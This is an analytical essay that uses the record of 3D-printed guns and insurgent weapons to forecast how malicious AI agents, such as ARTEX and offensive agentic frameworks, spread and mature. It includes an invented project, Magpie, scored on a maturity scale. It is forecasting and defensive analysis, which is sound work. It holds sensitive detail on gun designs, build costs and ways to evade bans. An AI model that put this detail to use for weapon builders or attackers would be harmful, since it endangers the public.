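# Learning curves of amateur weapon builders as a guide to malicious AI agents

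## The forecasting task and what counts as a mature project

A malicious AI agent is a language model that someone has connected to software tools and given a harmful task, such as breaking into a company's computers. People have built such agents since 2023. The early ones were crude. ChaosGPT, whose anonymous owner told it to destroy humanity, did little more than search the web and post on Twitter. By November 2026, the FBI was warning about ARTEX, a break-in tool that works with any language model, needs minimal expertise and kept spreading after its developer withdrew it (Greig, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, 2026).

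The forecasting task usually begins when a new project appears on a forum with a video of it working once, operated by its maker. A security team then has to estimate how long it will be before strangers can use something like it to do damage. The team would prepare very differently for six weeks than for three years, and the video doesn't help it judge which is more likely.

People who build weapons at home or in insurgent workshops are a possible guide to how makers of malicious AI agents will progress. Like those makers, they work without a company's laboratory or an army's budget. They share designs, fail often, and face opponents who try to stop them. Parts of their record also include dates and counts, covering longer periods than agent projects have existed.

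No published study seems to make the full comparison between amateur weapon builders and malicious AI agents. The closest is *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026), which breaks the expected harm from terrorism into attempt rate, success rate and severity. It cites counts of drone attacks by Mexican cartels: 5 in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. It does not fit a curve to these counts, though one could be fitted, and it judges the direction of each change but not its size. More often, writing on AI uses a weapon case as a single warning. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) uses Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult behind the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, to introduce what a similar group might do with AI help, but a rate of improvement can't be estimated from one attack. The method below therefore combines separate literatures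 on weapon histories, learning curves, uplift experiments, cyber risk models and incident reports.

### Agents, frameworks and open-weight models

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. To turn it into an autonomous agent, a programmer wraps it in ordinary software, known as a scaffold, which gives it tools and runs it in a loop. The scaffold sends the model the user's goal and a list of available tools, and the model replies with an action, such as a search or a command. The scaffold carries out the action and returns the result, which the model uses to choose the next step. The loop continues until the agent reaches the goal or the user runs out of money.

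An agentic offensive framework combines an AI model with a scaffold, the software that runs it, to break into computer systems. Developers often build these frameworks for authorised security testing, in which a client pays someone to attack its systems and report the weaknesses. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) describes two properties that matter for forecasting. First, the scaffold typically behaves the same way every time but the model does not, so two runs against the same target can end differently. Second, users can replace the model with a better one after the tool's release, which makes the tool stronger without further work by its developer. One research prototype, cochise, improved by a factor of 16 to 25 with the generation of models released around November 2025, according to its developers.

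The choice of model also determines who can shut a project down. Requests to a closed model pass through its developer's service, where staff can watch for abuse and close accounts. People can download an open-weight model's files and run them without the developer's supervision. As Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, users can remove such a model's safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. Projects that use open-weight models still face limits, because running a large model takes powerful hardware and open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

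How far open-weight models trail depends on the measure. Bengio and colleagues put the gap at less than a year. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found the leading open-weight model 93 days behind on general ability on 3 December 2026. Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a gap of 6 to 7 months on hacking ability. The two later estimates use different tests and different leading models, so the exact ratio between them means little. Barry's estimate is the better guide for a break-in tool because it measures hacking ability.

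### Misuse uplift

Misuse uplift is how much more harm a person can do with an AI system than with the other means available to them. A chatbot that explains how to pick a lock adds little for someone who could learn it from a library book. Showing that AI has amplified a person's abilities requires first defining the baseline, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states explicitly.

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) describes a 2023 exercise in which MIT students got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens. The exercise drew attention from policymakers and journalists, but it included no baseline comparison with an ordinary search engine. Follow-up studies that did measure uplift had less clear results. A fair comparison for hacking is even more demanding, because people without AI already have specialised software for finding weaknesses.

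Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, express the comparison as a ratio:

U = performance of the person with AI ÷ performance of the person without it

The unaided person can still use search engines, documentation and other common tools. If 2 novices in 20 finish a task with only these tools and 6 in 20 finish it with an agent, U is 3. Vaccaro and colleagues also want a group in which the AI works alone. This group may be the most informative one for autonomous agents, because if the agent does as well with nobody helping, the attacker's own skill no longer matters.

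When nobody succeeds unaided, the ratio goes to infinity. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a sign of a new capability that deserves the highest level of scrutiny. This is reasonable, but small groups will sometimes produce the same result by chance. Zero successes among 20 people are still compatible with a true success rate as high as about 14 per cent.

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) describes a trial in which one novice, using an unfamiliar agentic framework, tried to match 29 people who had entered a security contest the year before. A trial this small can show that a result is possible, but it cannot separate the tool's contribution from the novice's aptitude.

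A single ratio also doesn't show what kind of help an attacker got. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) distinguish between a better chance of success per attack (efficacy uplift), more attacks (volume uplift), and the ability to attack larger and better-defended victims (target uplift). A small business has reason to worry about volume uplift, while a bank has more reason to worry about target uplift.

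Uplift differs from maturity. A framework could spread to every criminal forum and still have an uplift close to 1, which would mean attackers had switched tools without doing more harm.

### Five stages of maturity

The working scale below was made for this comparison, and no agency uses it. Its cut-offs are judgement calls that another analyst could reasonably move. A "project" here means the original software or design together with its copies and modified versions, since those are what strangers end up using.

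| Maturity stage | Observation that places a project there |
|---|---|
| Demonstration | The maker completes the whole task once, against a real target or a safe stand-in, and leaves a dated record |
| Repeatable | The maker succeeds in at least half of ten or more counted attempts, on targets that played no part in development |
| Reproducible by strangers | At least two people with no contact with the maker complete the task from the published material alone |
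| Field use | Someone uses the project against a victim who has not consented, and investigators can tie the incident to it |
| Routine use | At least three unconnected groups cause incidents with it within six months |

Ten attempts is a low threshold, since five successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19 to 81 per cent. But a higher threshold would leave most amateur projects unscored, because amateurs rarely keep count.

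Projects do not necessarily reach the stages in order. A closed group may attack with a tool it has never shared, and so reach field use before any outsider can reproduce its work. It is safest to record a date for each stage and leave a blank where there is no evidence. If a single label is required, it should be the highest stage observed, with the blanks noted beside it. The recorded dates will tend to be later than the true ones, because attackers hide what they do and investigators publish weeks or months afterwards.

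Goldstein and Sastry's framework is the closest published precedent. They examine whether a system can do something harmful even once (plausibility), how well it does it (performance), and whether people use it that way in practice (observed use). Plausibility corresponds roughly to demonstration, and performance to repeatability. Under observed use they also consider frequency, because one terrorist asking a chatbot one question is a very different risk from dozens of groups doing it routinely. The five-stage scale reflects that difference by separating field use from routine use. Their framework has no step for use by strangers. It hardly needs one, because they wrote it for general-purpose AI systems, which developers typically release to large numbers of people, whereas a project on a forum starts with a single user.

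NASA has the best-known scale of this type. NASA researcher Stan Sadin devised a seven-level version in 1974, and the agency adopted nine levels in the 1990s, according to NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified*. At level 1, someone has observed and reported the basic principles. At level 9, the finished system has worked on an actual mission. NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)* gives each level an exit criterion, which is a specific piece of documented evidence. The five stages are modeled on this, so each label is tied to something an outsider can check.

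Beyond that, the two scales differ. NASA's levels suit an organisation that plans its tests and writes up the results, and they divide laboratory work more finely than any amateur record would support. Level 9 roughly corresponds to field use. NASA's scale has no level for reproduction by strangers, because a space agency has no reason to track whether strangers can build its spacecraft. The pace also differs. A noise-reducing engine part took seven years to go from basic concept to commercial airliners, which a NASA manager described as an almost meteoric rise.

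On NASA's technology readiness scale, a major improvement starts again at level 1 while the old design stays at level 9. This convention works badly for agents. Replacing the model inside a framework is often a major improvement, but the project keeps its users, instructions and copies, so it should stay at its current stage rather than return to demonstration. The count of attempts should restart, because the old success rate is no longer useful.

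### Reliability, controlled inputs and harm

Two projects at the same stage can pose quite different problems, so three more entries should accompany the stage label. Reliability is the share of attempts that succeed, recorded with the number of attempts and who made them. Independence from controlled inputs is how far a builder can do without parts, materials or services that someone else can refuse, trace or withdraw, such as ammunition for a gun builder or a paid account with a closed model for an agent project. Harm done is what victims have actually lost.

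Combining success rate and damage per success into one score loses too much information. Murray and colleagues calculate expected yearly damage from the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage per success. Suppose one tool succeeds 80 per cent of the time and costs each victim $5,000, while another succeeds 1 per cent of the time and costs each victim $400,000. Both do an expected $4,000 of damage per attempt. Against the first, a defender wants cheap protection for many small targets. A defender facing the second has reason to guard a few large targets and watch closely for any rise in the tool's success rate, because a rise to 2 per cent would double the expected damage.

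Across the nine attack scenarios that Murray and colleagues modelled, all four factors contributed to the increase in risk from AI, with no single one driving it. They advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, which come from expert judgement and from language models standing in for experts. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the size of the damage, than about probabilities, so estimates of future harm should have wider margins of error than estimates of reliability.

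Controlled inputs affect how long the four factors last, though they are not among them. If every copy of a tool depends on one company's model, that company can sharply reduce the number of working attackers by closing accounts. Nobody can do this once the tool runs equally well on an open-weight model. A cheap, unreliable project that depends on no one may therefore be a greater long-term threat than a polished one on a closed model, even while it does less harm.

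### An invented project, scored

Suppose a hypothetical project called Magpie looks for poorly protected customer databases and copies them. On 10 January its maker posts a video of one successful run against a practice server, using a closed model. On 2 March the maker publishes a log of 20 runs on unfamiliar practice servers, 11 of them successful. By 20 May two strangers have working copies and report 6 successes in 30 attempts between them. On 14 August a group with no tie to the maker takes 4,000 customer records from a small retailer, and investigators trace the theft to Magpie.

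A defender scoring Magpie on 1 September would record its stage as field use. Its reliability is 55 per cent when its maker runs it and 20 per cent when strangers do. Some of that drop probably reflects the strangers' lack of practical know-how, the skill that people gain through practice and that written instructions do not fully convey, though the strangers may also have picked harder targets. Magpie still has one important controlled input, the account with the closed model. The harm so far is one retailer's records and, say, $30,000 in clean-up costs. The uplift is unknown, because nobody has checked how many of the same databases a free scanning program would have found.

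Later in the example, on 20 October, a user gets equally good results from an open-weight model, and by 3 February a third unconnected group has caused an incident. When did Magpie mature?

| What "mature" means | Date | Days since the demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| The maker can repeat the result | 2 March | 51 |
| Strangers can reproduce it | 20 May | 130 |
| Someone has used it on a real victim | 14 August | 216 |
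| It works without a closed model | 20 October | 283 |
| Three unconnected groups have used it | 3 February | 389 |

The longest of these intervals is nearly eight times the shortest, even though nobody disputes the facts. Someone who wants agent projects to look explosive can therefore choose 51 days, while a sceptic can choose 389. The only protection is to fix the definition before looking at the dates and apply the same one to weapons and agents. A defender asking how long it takes before strangers do damage would use 216 days, because the August thieves had no link to the maker. If the maker had robbed the retailer in person, that row would have the same date but would not answer the defender's question.

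The date when printed firearms matured depends just as much on the definition. It is 2013 if maturity means the first working example, the single-shot Liberator pistol, and 2020 if it means a gun that strangers can finish without any regulated part, the semi-automatic FGC-9.

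## The hobbyist record of printed firearms since 2013

Since May 2013, hobbyists have published designs for 3D-printed guns. They announce and debate their releases in public, which makes their record the easiest weapon record to turn into a timeline. The designs improved a great deal between 2013 and 2020, but recorded use by criminals and extremists stayed rare until about 2020 and then grew. A forecaster who treats progress in the designs as a measure of malicious use, or the reverse, will be wrong by years.

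### From the Liberator to the Urutau

*3D-Printed Firearms and Terrorism* (Dass, 2024) uses a standard division of printed guns into three types, based on how much of the gun is printed. Fully printed guns are plastic apart from minor pieces. Hybrids add unregulated metal parts. Parts-kit guns combine a printed frame with factory-made gun components. They are the most reliable type but are hard to finish in countries that ban the sale of those components.

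The Liberator was a fully printed single-shot pistol. Defense Distributed, a group co-founded by the law student Cody Wilson, released it on 6 May 2013, according to Stian Lothe's history of printed guns for the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, though other accounts say 5 May. A well-made copy lasts eight to ten shots, but Dass reports that several police agencies test-fired the pistol and judged it potentially lethal. If the agencies built their copies from the published files, outsiders could reproduce the Liberator very early, although a police laboratory has more skill than the average outsider.

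A later hybrid, the Shuty AP-9, was designed by someone who called himself Derwood. It needed several parts that a builder had to buy factory-made or machine in a workshop, so people without a workshop in countries that restrict such parts could not easily finish one. The evidence shows only that the design reached the demonstration stage.

The FGC-9, released in March 2020, removed that obstacle. Its designer, Jacob Duygu, started from the Shuty and produced a semi-automatic gun with no component that European law regulates. Strangers could reproduce it. Finnish police uncovered a four-man cell in July 2023 that had made several, and British police found one in a raid on a separate group accused of planning an attack in Leeds. Insurgents in Myanmar have also used it in combat, so it counts as field use. A second version, released in April 2021, is treated here as part of the same project.

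*Beyond the FGC-9* (Füredi, 2025) dates the release of plans for the Urutau, a Brazilian hybrid, to 21 August 2024. Sources disagree about when development began. War on the Rocks, a national security publication, dates the work to between 2021 and 2024, while the trade site 3D Printing Industry says it started in 2019. Brazilian prosecutors have charged an engineer with developing the design, and investigators estimate that a copy costs about $115 to $155 to build. The design has spread beyond Brazil, so people unconnected to its developer have probably reproduced it.

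In March 2026 the libertarian magazine Reason published an article headed *3D-Printed Guns Are Getting Good*. Its reporter assembled two parts-kit guns in an afternoon. The pistol took little more than half an hour, though its magazine slipped out during firing. This wouldn't qualify as reproduction by a stranger, because an expert who tests designs for a living stood beside the reporter throughout and the metal parts came from factories.

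| Design | Release | Main change | Highest stage with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberator | May 2013 | Almost everything comes off the printer | Reproducible by strangers, probably in 2013 |
| Shuty AP-9 | Between the Liberator and the FGC-9 | Metal parts where plastic is too weak | Demonstration |
| FGC-9 | March 2020 | No part regulated in Europe | Field use, between 2021 and 2023 |
| FGC-9, second version | April 2021 | Improved parts | Same project as the FGC-9 |
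| Urutau | August 2024 | Easier to build | Reproducible by strangers, probably |

The repeatable stage is missing from the last column because amateurs seldom count their attempts. One of the few clear counts comes from a Texas engineering firm, which in 2013 fired 50 rounds from a metal pistol made on an industrial printer. So a durable printed gun existed in the Liberator's first year, but at a price no hobbyist would pay.

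The dates do not show steady acceleration either. The FGC-9 came 82 months after the Liberator, its second version 13 months later, and the Urutau 40 months after that. In April 2021, progress would have appeared to be speeding up sixfold. The 13-month gap also differs from the others because it separates a design from its own revision. Adding minor variants to the list would shorten the gaps, and dropping the revision would leave only two, of 82 and 53 months.

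### The takedown order and what followed

Two days after Defense Distributed released the files for the Liberator, the US State Department demanded that it remove them. By then people had downloaded them more than 100,000 times. The government won the early court cases on national security grounds but settled in 2018. A 2021 ruling allowed publication under a licence.

According to Lothe, these legal troubles led to the decentralised community that soon formed. Its members shared files freely, so making one company comply would no longer stop the files from spreading. *Lawsuits, Rivalries, and Trolls* (Basra, 2024) describes how people in the movement evade later bans. One streamer discussed new prototypes over video game footage so that the platform's moderators wouldn't notice. A prominent designer, known online as Ivan the Troll, lost his Twitter account after a US senator lobbied for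 his removal. He returned under another name and released a gun accessory named after the senator.

The order failed to take the Liberator out of circulation. Whether it also backfired can't be determined, because nobody knows what would have happened without it. The community might have formed anyway, since many of its members regard owning a gun as a universal right. Nearly seven years passed before the FGC-9 appeared, and it might have appeared sooner without the lawsuits.

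Restrictions on physical goods have worked better. In 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld federal regulation of kits that buyers finish at home with common tools. Major kit sellers then closed, according to Reason magazine, including one that had sold more than 200,000 kits without serial numbers in California alone over six years. Wilson, who has good reason to play down a defeat, told the magazine that much of the kit trade was dead. Printing a gun for personal use stayed legal under federal law and in most states, and hobbyists kept doing it. A defender should therefore adjust a forecast very little when a design disappears from a website, and more when the main supplier of a necessary part closes.

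### How the designs improved

Most of the progress came from reusing earlier designs. The Liberator took its name and single-shot concept from an American pistol of the Second World War. Duygu built on the Shuty, and others then built on Duygu's work. Tom's Hardware, a technology site, describes several guns that followed the FGC-9, including one that needs even fewer specially made metal parts. A designer who starts from a working gun can concentrate on its worst remaining problem. The development time of a late design therefore understates the work behind it. The Urutau took three to five years, but its makers began with six to eight years of other people's results.

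The work is also divided among many people. Ivan the Troll solved one of the hardest problems in the FGC-9 and later worked closely with Duygu on the second version. The Urutau's Brazilian designer collaborated with gun enthusiasts in the United States. Others test and review new releases, make video tutorials or sell parts. One parts maker told Reason that its sales had grown from three or four a day to thousands of orders a month. Some developers have registered a non-profit corporation, which Basra takes as a sign of closer coordination than outsiders had assumed.

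Wilson charges for access to a library of designs, and rival developers accuse him of profiting from work they gave away. By 2026 the two sides were suing each other over copyright. New designs have kept appearing, although disputes like this could slow a movement that depends on reusing other people's work.

Public testing lets users report problems that the designer never encountered. Dass writes that online groups constantly test new designs and that builders pass on what went wrong. An annual shooting competition for home-made guns also exposes weak designs in public. These tests help the next designer much more than they help a forecaster. One report of a cracked part is enough for a designer to start fixing it, but a forecaster estimating reliability would also need to know how many copies did not crack.

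The manuals changed too. Most instructions for printed guns assumed an American reader, who can buy gun parts legally and thinks in inches. Duygu wrote the FGC-9's guide for people elsewhere, in metric units and small steps. Lothe and Dass disagree about how much skill a reader still needs. Lothe considers basic skills enough, and points to a 14-year-old in Santa Rosa, California, whom police arrested in February 2024 with a printer and a pistol frame. Dass says that making a printed gun takes considerable skill and that its quality depends heavily on the maker's experience. The cases fit Dass's view better. The boy's pistol was unfinished, and a British extremist, Daniel Harris, went to prison after trying to print a gun and failing to produce anything that resembled one.

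The largest change was in the designs' reliance on controlled inputs. The Liberator avoided regulated parts by using almost no metal, and it wore out within ten shots. The Shuty was stronger but needed parts that many countries control. The FGC-9 was the first of these designs that was durable and needed no regulated parts, though controls on ammunition still applied. In March 2024, Italian police arrested a 23-year-old who had made an FGC-9 and then tried to make the ammunition too.

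Local law determines which inputs are controlled. American hobbyists have little need for an FGC-9 because they can order factory-made parts and print only the frame. The same design can therefore matter far more to hobbyists in Germany than to those in Texas.

Some of the improvement came from better and cheaper printers rather than from gun designers. The first 3D printer under $10,000 went on sale in 2007, and a 2014 model aimed at beginners cost $349. Ten years later, an entry-level machine cost $200 to $300, produced better work and needed less adjustment. A Liberator built in 2024 would probably have come out better than one built in 2013 from the same file. A learning curve drawn as if all the improvement came from the designers' accumulated attempts will exaggerate how quickly they learned.

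### The early alarm and the slow arrival of use

The Liberator caused immediate alarm. Within a week of its release, two journalists from the Mail on Sunday, a British newspaper, printed the parts on a £1,700 machine and carried them onto a Eurostar train. An Israeli television crew smuggled an assembled copy into parliament. Commentators warned that someone could use a plastic gun to hijack a plane or assassinate a president. By mid-2024, eleven years later, no such hijacking or assassination had taken place.

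Dass's database gives some idea of the gap between downloading a file, which takes a minute and commits nobody to anything, and using it. Dass, of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore, has collected 165 cases worldwide between 2013 and March 2024, counting any report of an arrest, a raid or the discovery of a printed gun or component. Even if every case had started with a Liberator file from those first two days, that would be about one case for every 600 downloads. The true rate for the Liberator must be far lower, since most of the cases involve other designs, though unreported cases would raise it.

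About 60 per cent of the 165 cases were ordinary crime and 15 per cent had links to terrorism. The perpetrator fired the weapon in only one of the 20 far-right cases. Dass suggests that effective policing may explain why the other 19 failed. Although this is plausible, the database draws on arrests, raids and seizures, so it is bound to consist mostly of people whom the police stopped early, and it omits builders who never attracted attention.

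A separate dataset covers 35 far-right incidents in 18 countries from January 2017 to 1 June 2024. It draws on daily press searches in six languages and on court and police records. It includes only cases with a far-right motive and a clear intention to use 3D printing for guns or gun accessories. Having the design files could be enough for inclusion, and in 12 cases the suspects had only the files. In the other 23 they had tried to make or obtain a gun or accessory, and at least 15 of those cases involved an FGC-9 or one of its variants. Police or journalists connected 19 of the 35 incidents to a violent plot.

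| Period | Far-right incidents |
|---|---|
| 2017 to 2019 | 2 |
| 2020 | 4 |
| 2021 | 8 |
| 2022 | 8 |
| 2023 | 11 |
| 2024, to 1 June | 2 |

The increase begins in 2020, the year the FGC-9 was released, and that gun's share of the cases suggests that the design contributed. But 2020 was also the first year of the pandemic. Two months into the outbreak, Americans had an estimated 870,000 3D printers at home, and people everywhere were spending more time online, where both extremists and gun designers gather. The incident counts are also small, so a rise from 8 to 11 could easily be chance.

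One explanation for why so few people used the guns is Dass's argument that extremists turn to them mainly where conventional guns are hard to get. A black-market gun in Europe costs around £5,000 and a printed one a few hundred pounds, whereas jihadist groups in the Middle East and North Africa can easily buy conventional weapons. Scarcity can't be the whole explanation, because the suspects in 6 of the 23 far-right cases also owned conventional guns. Some of them wanted a printed gun as a symbol or to add to a collection.

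Dass also notes that attackers tend to copy methods that have already worked, and that jihadists had no successful attack with a printed gun to copy. If that is right, use could stay low for years after a design becomes good enough, then rise quickly after one well-known successful attack. The Jamestown Foundation, a US research institute, has since reported growing interest in printed guns among Islamist militants.

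Criminals seem more willing to adopt printed guns. In July 2026 Chilean police arrested 58 people in a case against a ring that made printed guns and sold them through social media, as 24 Horas reported in *Carabinera y militar involucrados* (2026). The next month police in southern Brazil arrested 15 people suspected of printing guns for sale to other criminals, according to Correio do Povo's *Polícia prende 15 suspeitos de fabricar armas com impressoras 3D*. An FGC-9 costs roughly $150 to $500 to make and sells for $1,500 to $3,000. Neither case proves routine use, which would take several unconnected groups. But both show that buyers no longer have to build the guns themselves, so the skill needed to make a gun limits its spread less than it did.

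### Halle, Myanmar and Manhattan

Stephan Balliet was the only far-right attacker in Dass's database who fired a weapon. On 9 October 2019 he tried to force his way into a synagogue in Halle, Germany, while streaming the attack online. The door held, and he shot dead a passer-by and then a man in a Turkish restaurant. Five of his six guns were home-made, and several of these included printed parts. They malfunctioned, which reduced the number of victims.

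Balliet also had a factory-made gun, but he relied on improvised weapons because he wanted to prove that they worked. He had published a document listing their costs and shortcomings. The attack failed to show that the weapons worked, but other extremists still regarded it as a success, and police later found the document in the possession of several far-right plotters. The Halle attack came five months before the release of the FGC-9, so field use of partly printed guns began before a good design was available, with an attacker who knew that his weapons might fail.

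Myanmar is the clearest case of printed guns in sustained use. After the 2021 military coup, poorly armed resistance fighters began making the FGC-9. According to one account that Reason cites, they used printed guns early in the war to train recruits and to ambush soldiers and take their better weapons. This account supports the conclusion that a gun that only has to last until its owner captures a better one can be useful in small numbers and doesn't have to be very reliable. It doesn't support the much stronger claim, made by advocates in the same article, that printed guns brought the insurgents close to victory. Chechen fighters had earlier used home-made submachine guns, which cost about $100 each, to capture better weapons in the same way.

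The kind of targeted killing that people had feared in 2013 happened on 4 December 2024, when Luigi Mangione shot Brian Thompson, the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, outside a Manhattan hotel. Mangione's use of a partly printed pistol remained an allegation until August 2026. He then admitted the shooting in federal court and said that he had made the gun with the help of a 3D printer, as The Vindicator's *Mangione pleads guilty in case of CEO killing* (2026) reports. JURIST's *Luigi Mangione pleads guilty to federal stalking charges* adds that he had fitted it with a silencer. Lothe notes that surveillance footage shows the gun malfunctioning during the attack.

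Mangione pleaded guilty to two federal stalking charges, one for stalking that resulted in death. The federal judge is due to sentence him on 18 December 2026 and could give him life in prison. According to *Luigi Mangione returns to court this month* (Miller, 2026), his lawyers want a New York court to dismiss the separate state murder case because he has already pleaded guilty over the same events, and that court has a hearing on 10 December.

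Commentators in 2013 were right that somebody would eventually carry out a prominent killing with a printed gun, though it took 11 years and 7 months. They had imagined an all-plastic pistol passing through a metal detector, but Thompson died on a street with no detector. Wilson told Reason that he had long expected a shooting like this to bring a decisive crackdown, and that it had not done so.

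### Forgotten designs and uncounted guns

More than 2,100 plans for printed guns and gun parts are available online, and the table above lists only five designs. Many of the other plans are for accessories or small variations, but a large number of designs must have attracted no users or been too hard to build, and few people write histories of those. A forecaster who averages the time to maturity of the Liberator, the FGC-9 and the Urutau is using only successful designs, and will expect too much of a new project picked at random from a forum.

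Whether to count abandoned designs depends on the question. An estimate of one particular project's chance of success should include them, because leaving them out could inflate the answer enormously. But successful designs are the right cases to study when estimating how soon anyone will have a working design, because attackers can ignore the failures and copy whatever works. Attackers did this in the far-right cases, where one family of designs accounted for about two-thirds of the attempts to make or obtain a gun or accessory.

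Arrest figures have a different problem because they reflect policing as well as building. Britain has 9 of the 35 far-right incidents, more than any other country. Its strict gun laws may push extremists towards printing. But British prosecutors can also charge people under terrorism law for possessing design files, and three of the nine cases involved only files. Someone who had only files might never be counted in a country without such a law. Police also overlook printed guns, which can pass for toys and carry no serial number.

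Growth looks much steeper in broader statistics. Police in California recovered 26 "ghost guns" at crime scenes in 2015 and more than 12,000 in 2021, but the term covers any gun without a serial number, and most of the American trade consisted of kits rather than printed guns. In Ontario, the number of privately made guns that police submitted for tracing, which also includes guns that were not printed, rose from 5 in 2020 to 213 in 2023. That is about a 43-fold increase, while far-right incidents worldwide rose less than threefold over the same three years, from 4 to 11.

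Counts of far-right cases are always incomplete for the most recent years, because a motive may become public long after the arrest. Australian police arrested Artem Vasilyev in September 2021 and found an FGC-9 that he had made. Prosecutors did not publicly set out his white nationalist motive until his trial in May 2024, so the case could not have been counted as far-right for more than two and a half years. The same is presumably true of some arrests from 2024 and 2025, so a drop at the end of the series is not yet good evidence of a decline.

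## The insurgent record of bombs, rockets and drones

Insurgents build weapons to use them, so more of their attempts end in attacks that outsiders can date and count. Their opponents also change their defences in response, a problem hobbyists seldom face. Four programmes are well enough known to compare: the mortars and bombs of the Provisional Irish Republican Army (IRA), the rockets of Hamas, the factories and drones of Islamic State, and the roadside bombs of the Iraq war. The weapons improved in all four, but the harm done per attack often rose much more slowly, and in Iraq it fell.

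### The IRA's mortars and bombs

The IRA fought British rule in Northern Ireland from 1969 until its final ceasefire in 1997. It first fired home-made mortars in 1972, after stronger defences at police stations and army bases made its usual attacks harder. Brian Jackson and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, describe the mortars' early failures in *Aptitude for Destruction* (2005), a study of how terrorist groups learn. Shells flew off course, sometimes into residential areas and schools, and killed and maimed civilians. Many of those that reached their targets didn't explode. Some mortars blew up and killed the people firing them.

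The most lethal mortar attack, which killed nine police officers at Newry on 28 February 1985, came 13 years after the first. The IRA had fired a single mortar at another base the previous November, possibly as a rehearsal. It used nine mortars at Newry, but one shell caused most of the deaths when it hit a temporary canteen, so the result depended on luck as well as skill.

Later attacks had more famous targets and did less damage. A shell exploded in the garden of 10 Downing Street in February 1991 and killed nobody. In March 1994 the IRA attacked Heathrow airport three times within a week, and none of the shells exploded, though people still disagree about whether the IRA meant them to. That same month a Mark 15 mortar brought down an army helicopter at Crossmaglen, but everyone on board survived, according to Grey Dynamics' *Barrack Busters*. RAND treats Downing Street and Heathrow as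 the rewards of long effort, which is right if the aim was publicity and disruption, but deaths per attack did not rise steadily after 1985.

The name Mark 15 implies at least 15 versions in about 20 years, but as with printed guns, a numbered version may be a new weapon or a small revision. *The Provisional Irish Republican Army and the Development of Mortars* describes a programme that lasted for almost all of the group's active life. It began out of tactical necessity, and good organisation helped it succeed.

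The IRA's bombs are a clearer example of learning. In the early years they killed more of its own members than the British Army did. Specialists then began making standard components with built-in safety features, and RAND reports that the number of IRA members killed per bombing operation fell greatly. This is close to a learning curve in the strict sense, because it relates accumulated attempts to deaths among the bombers. However, RAND's account has no yearly figures, so it doesn't show how fast the rate fell.

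### Hamas's rockets

Hamas, the Palestinian group that has ruled Gaza since 2007, fired its first home-made rockets in October 2001. They flew about 4 kilometres. Rocket fire from Gaza first killed people inside Israel 32 months later, in the town of Sderot.

By November 2012 Hamas could fire about 75 kilometres, far enough to threaten Tel Aviv, partly because Iran had supplied longer-range rockets. In May 2021 it claimed a range of 250 kilometres. Even allowing for some exaggeration, that is about 60 times its range 20 years earlier.

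The range of the rockets was a poor guide to how many people they would kill. In the 11 days of fighting in May 2021, Palestinian groups fired more than 4,300 rockets. The Israeli military said that about 15 per cent of them fell inside Gaza. The rest killed about a dozen people in Israel, or roughly one for every 350 launches. Many rockets were too inaccurate to hit a particular target, and Israel had warning sirens, shelters and, since 2011, the Iron Dome system, which shoots down rockets heading for populated areas.

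The rockets did the most damage when they supported a ground assault. On 7 October 2023 Hamas launched thousands of them as cover for an assault in which attackers killed about 1,200 people. A forecast based on the rocket programme alone would have missed this.

### Islamic State's factories and drones

Islamic State captured the Iraqi city of Mosul in June 2014 and gained workshops, machinery and skilled workers. Investigators from Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that traces weapons, visited some of the workshops in late 2016 as Iraqi forces retook the city. They found standard measurements and quality checks, and estimated that the group had produced tens of thousands of shells and rockets. Few insurgent groups have organised manufacturing so well. Production depended on holding a large city and on suppliers across the Turkish border, and it ended when the group lost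 both.

Islamic State's drone programme developed faster. The group was filming from shop-bought drones by August 2014. In October 2016 a booby-trapped drone killed two Kurdish fighters in northern Iraq. Within a few months the group was carrying out dozens of drone bombings a month. General Raymond Thomas, who led US special operations forces, recalled a day in the battle for Mosul when about 70 drones were in the air and the Iraqi advance nearly stopped. By the end of 2017 such attacks had become rare.

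Islamic State's drone bombing thus went from its first killing to routine use, and then almost stopped, in little more than a year. The group could move so quickly because manufacturers had already solved the hardest problem, making a small aircraft that a beginner can fly. Relying on commercial drones also made the group vulnerable to changes by the manufacturer. In 2017 DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, changed its software so that its products would not fly over much of Iraq and Syria. It is hard to say how much this contributed to the decline, because users could sometimes get round the restriction and Islamic State was also losing its territory, its workshops and many of its operators.

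### Roadside bombs against changing defences

After the US-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, many separate groups planted bombs beside roads. Incidents, including bombs that troops found before they went off, rose from dozens a month in the summer of 2003 to more than 2,000 a month at the peak in 2006 and 2007. Roadside bombs caused roughly half of all American combat deaths in the war.

Both sides adapted repeatedly. The Americans put more armour on their vehicles, and some bombers used larger charges or armour-piercing bombs. When the Americans jammed radio signals, insurgents went back to older triggers that needed no radio. Congress gave the Pentagon's counter-bomb organisation more than $18 billion between 2006 and 2011.

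The number of bombs kept rising for four years, but US officials calculated that by 2007 insurgents needed several times as many bombs to cause one casualty as they had at the start. Insurgents were learning to make and place more bombs while the Americans were learning to survive them. Total casualties stayed high because the number of bombs grew faster than their effectiveness fell. A forecaster would have needed to track both attacks and casualties per bomb, since attack counts alone would have overstated the bombers' progress and casualties per bomb alone would have missed the danger.

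The number of bombs fell sharply from late 2007. By then, many Sunni tribes had turned against the insurgents, more US troops were living among the population, and raids were removing the people who financed and built the bombs. These changes fit the decline better than armour and jammers, which can't explain its timing because the Americans had been adding both for years.

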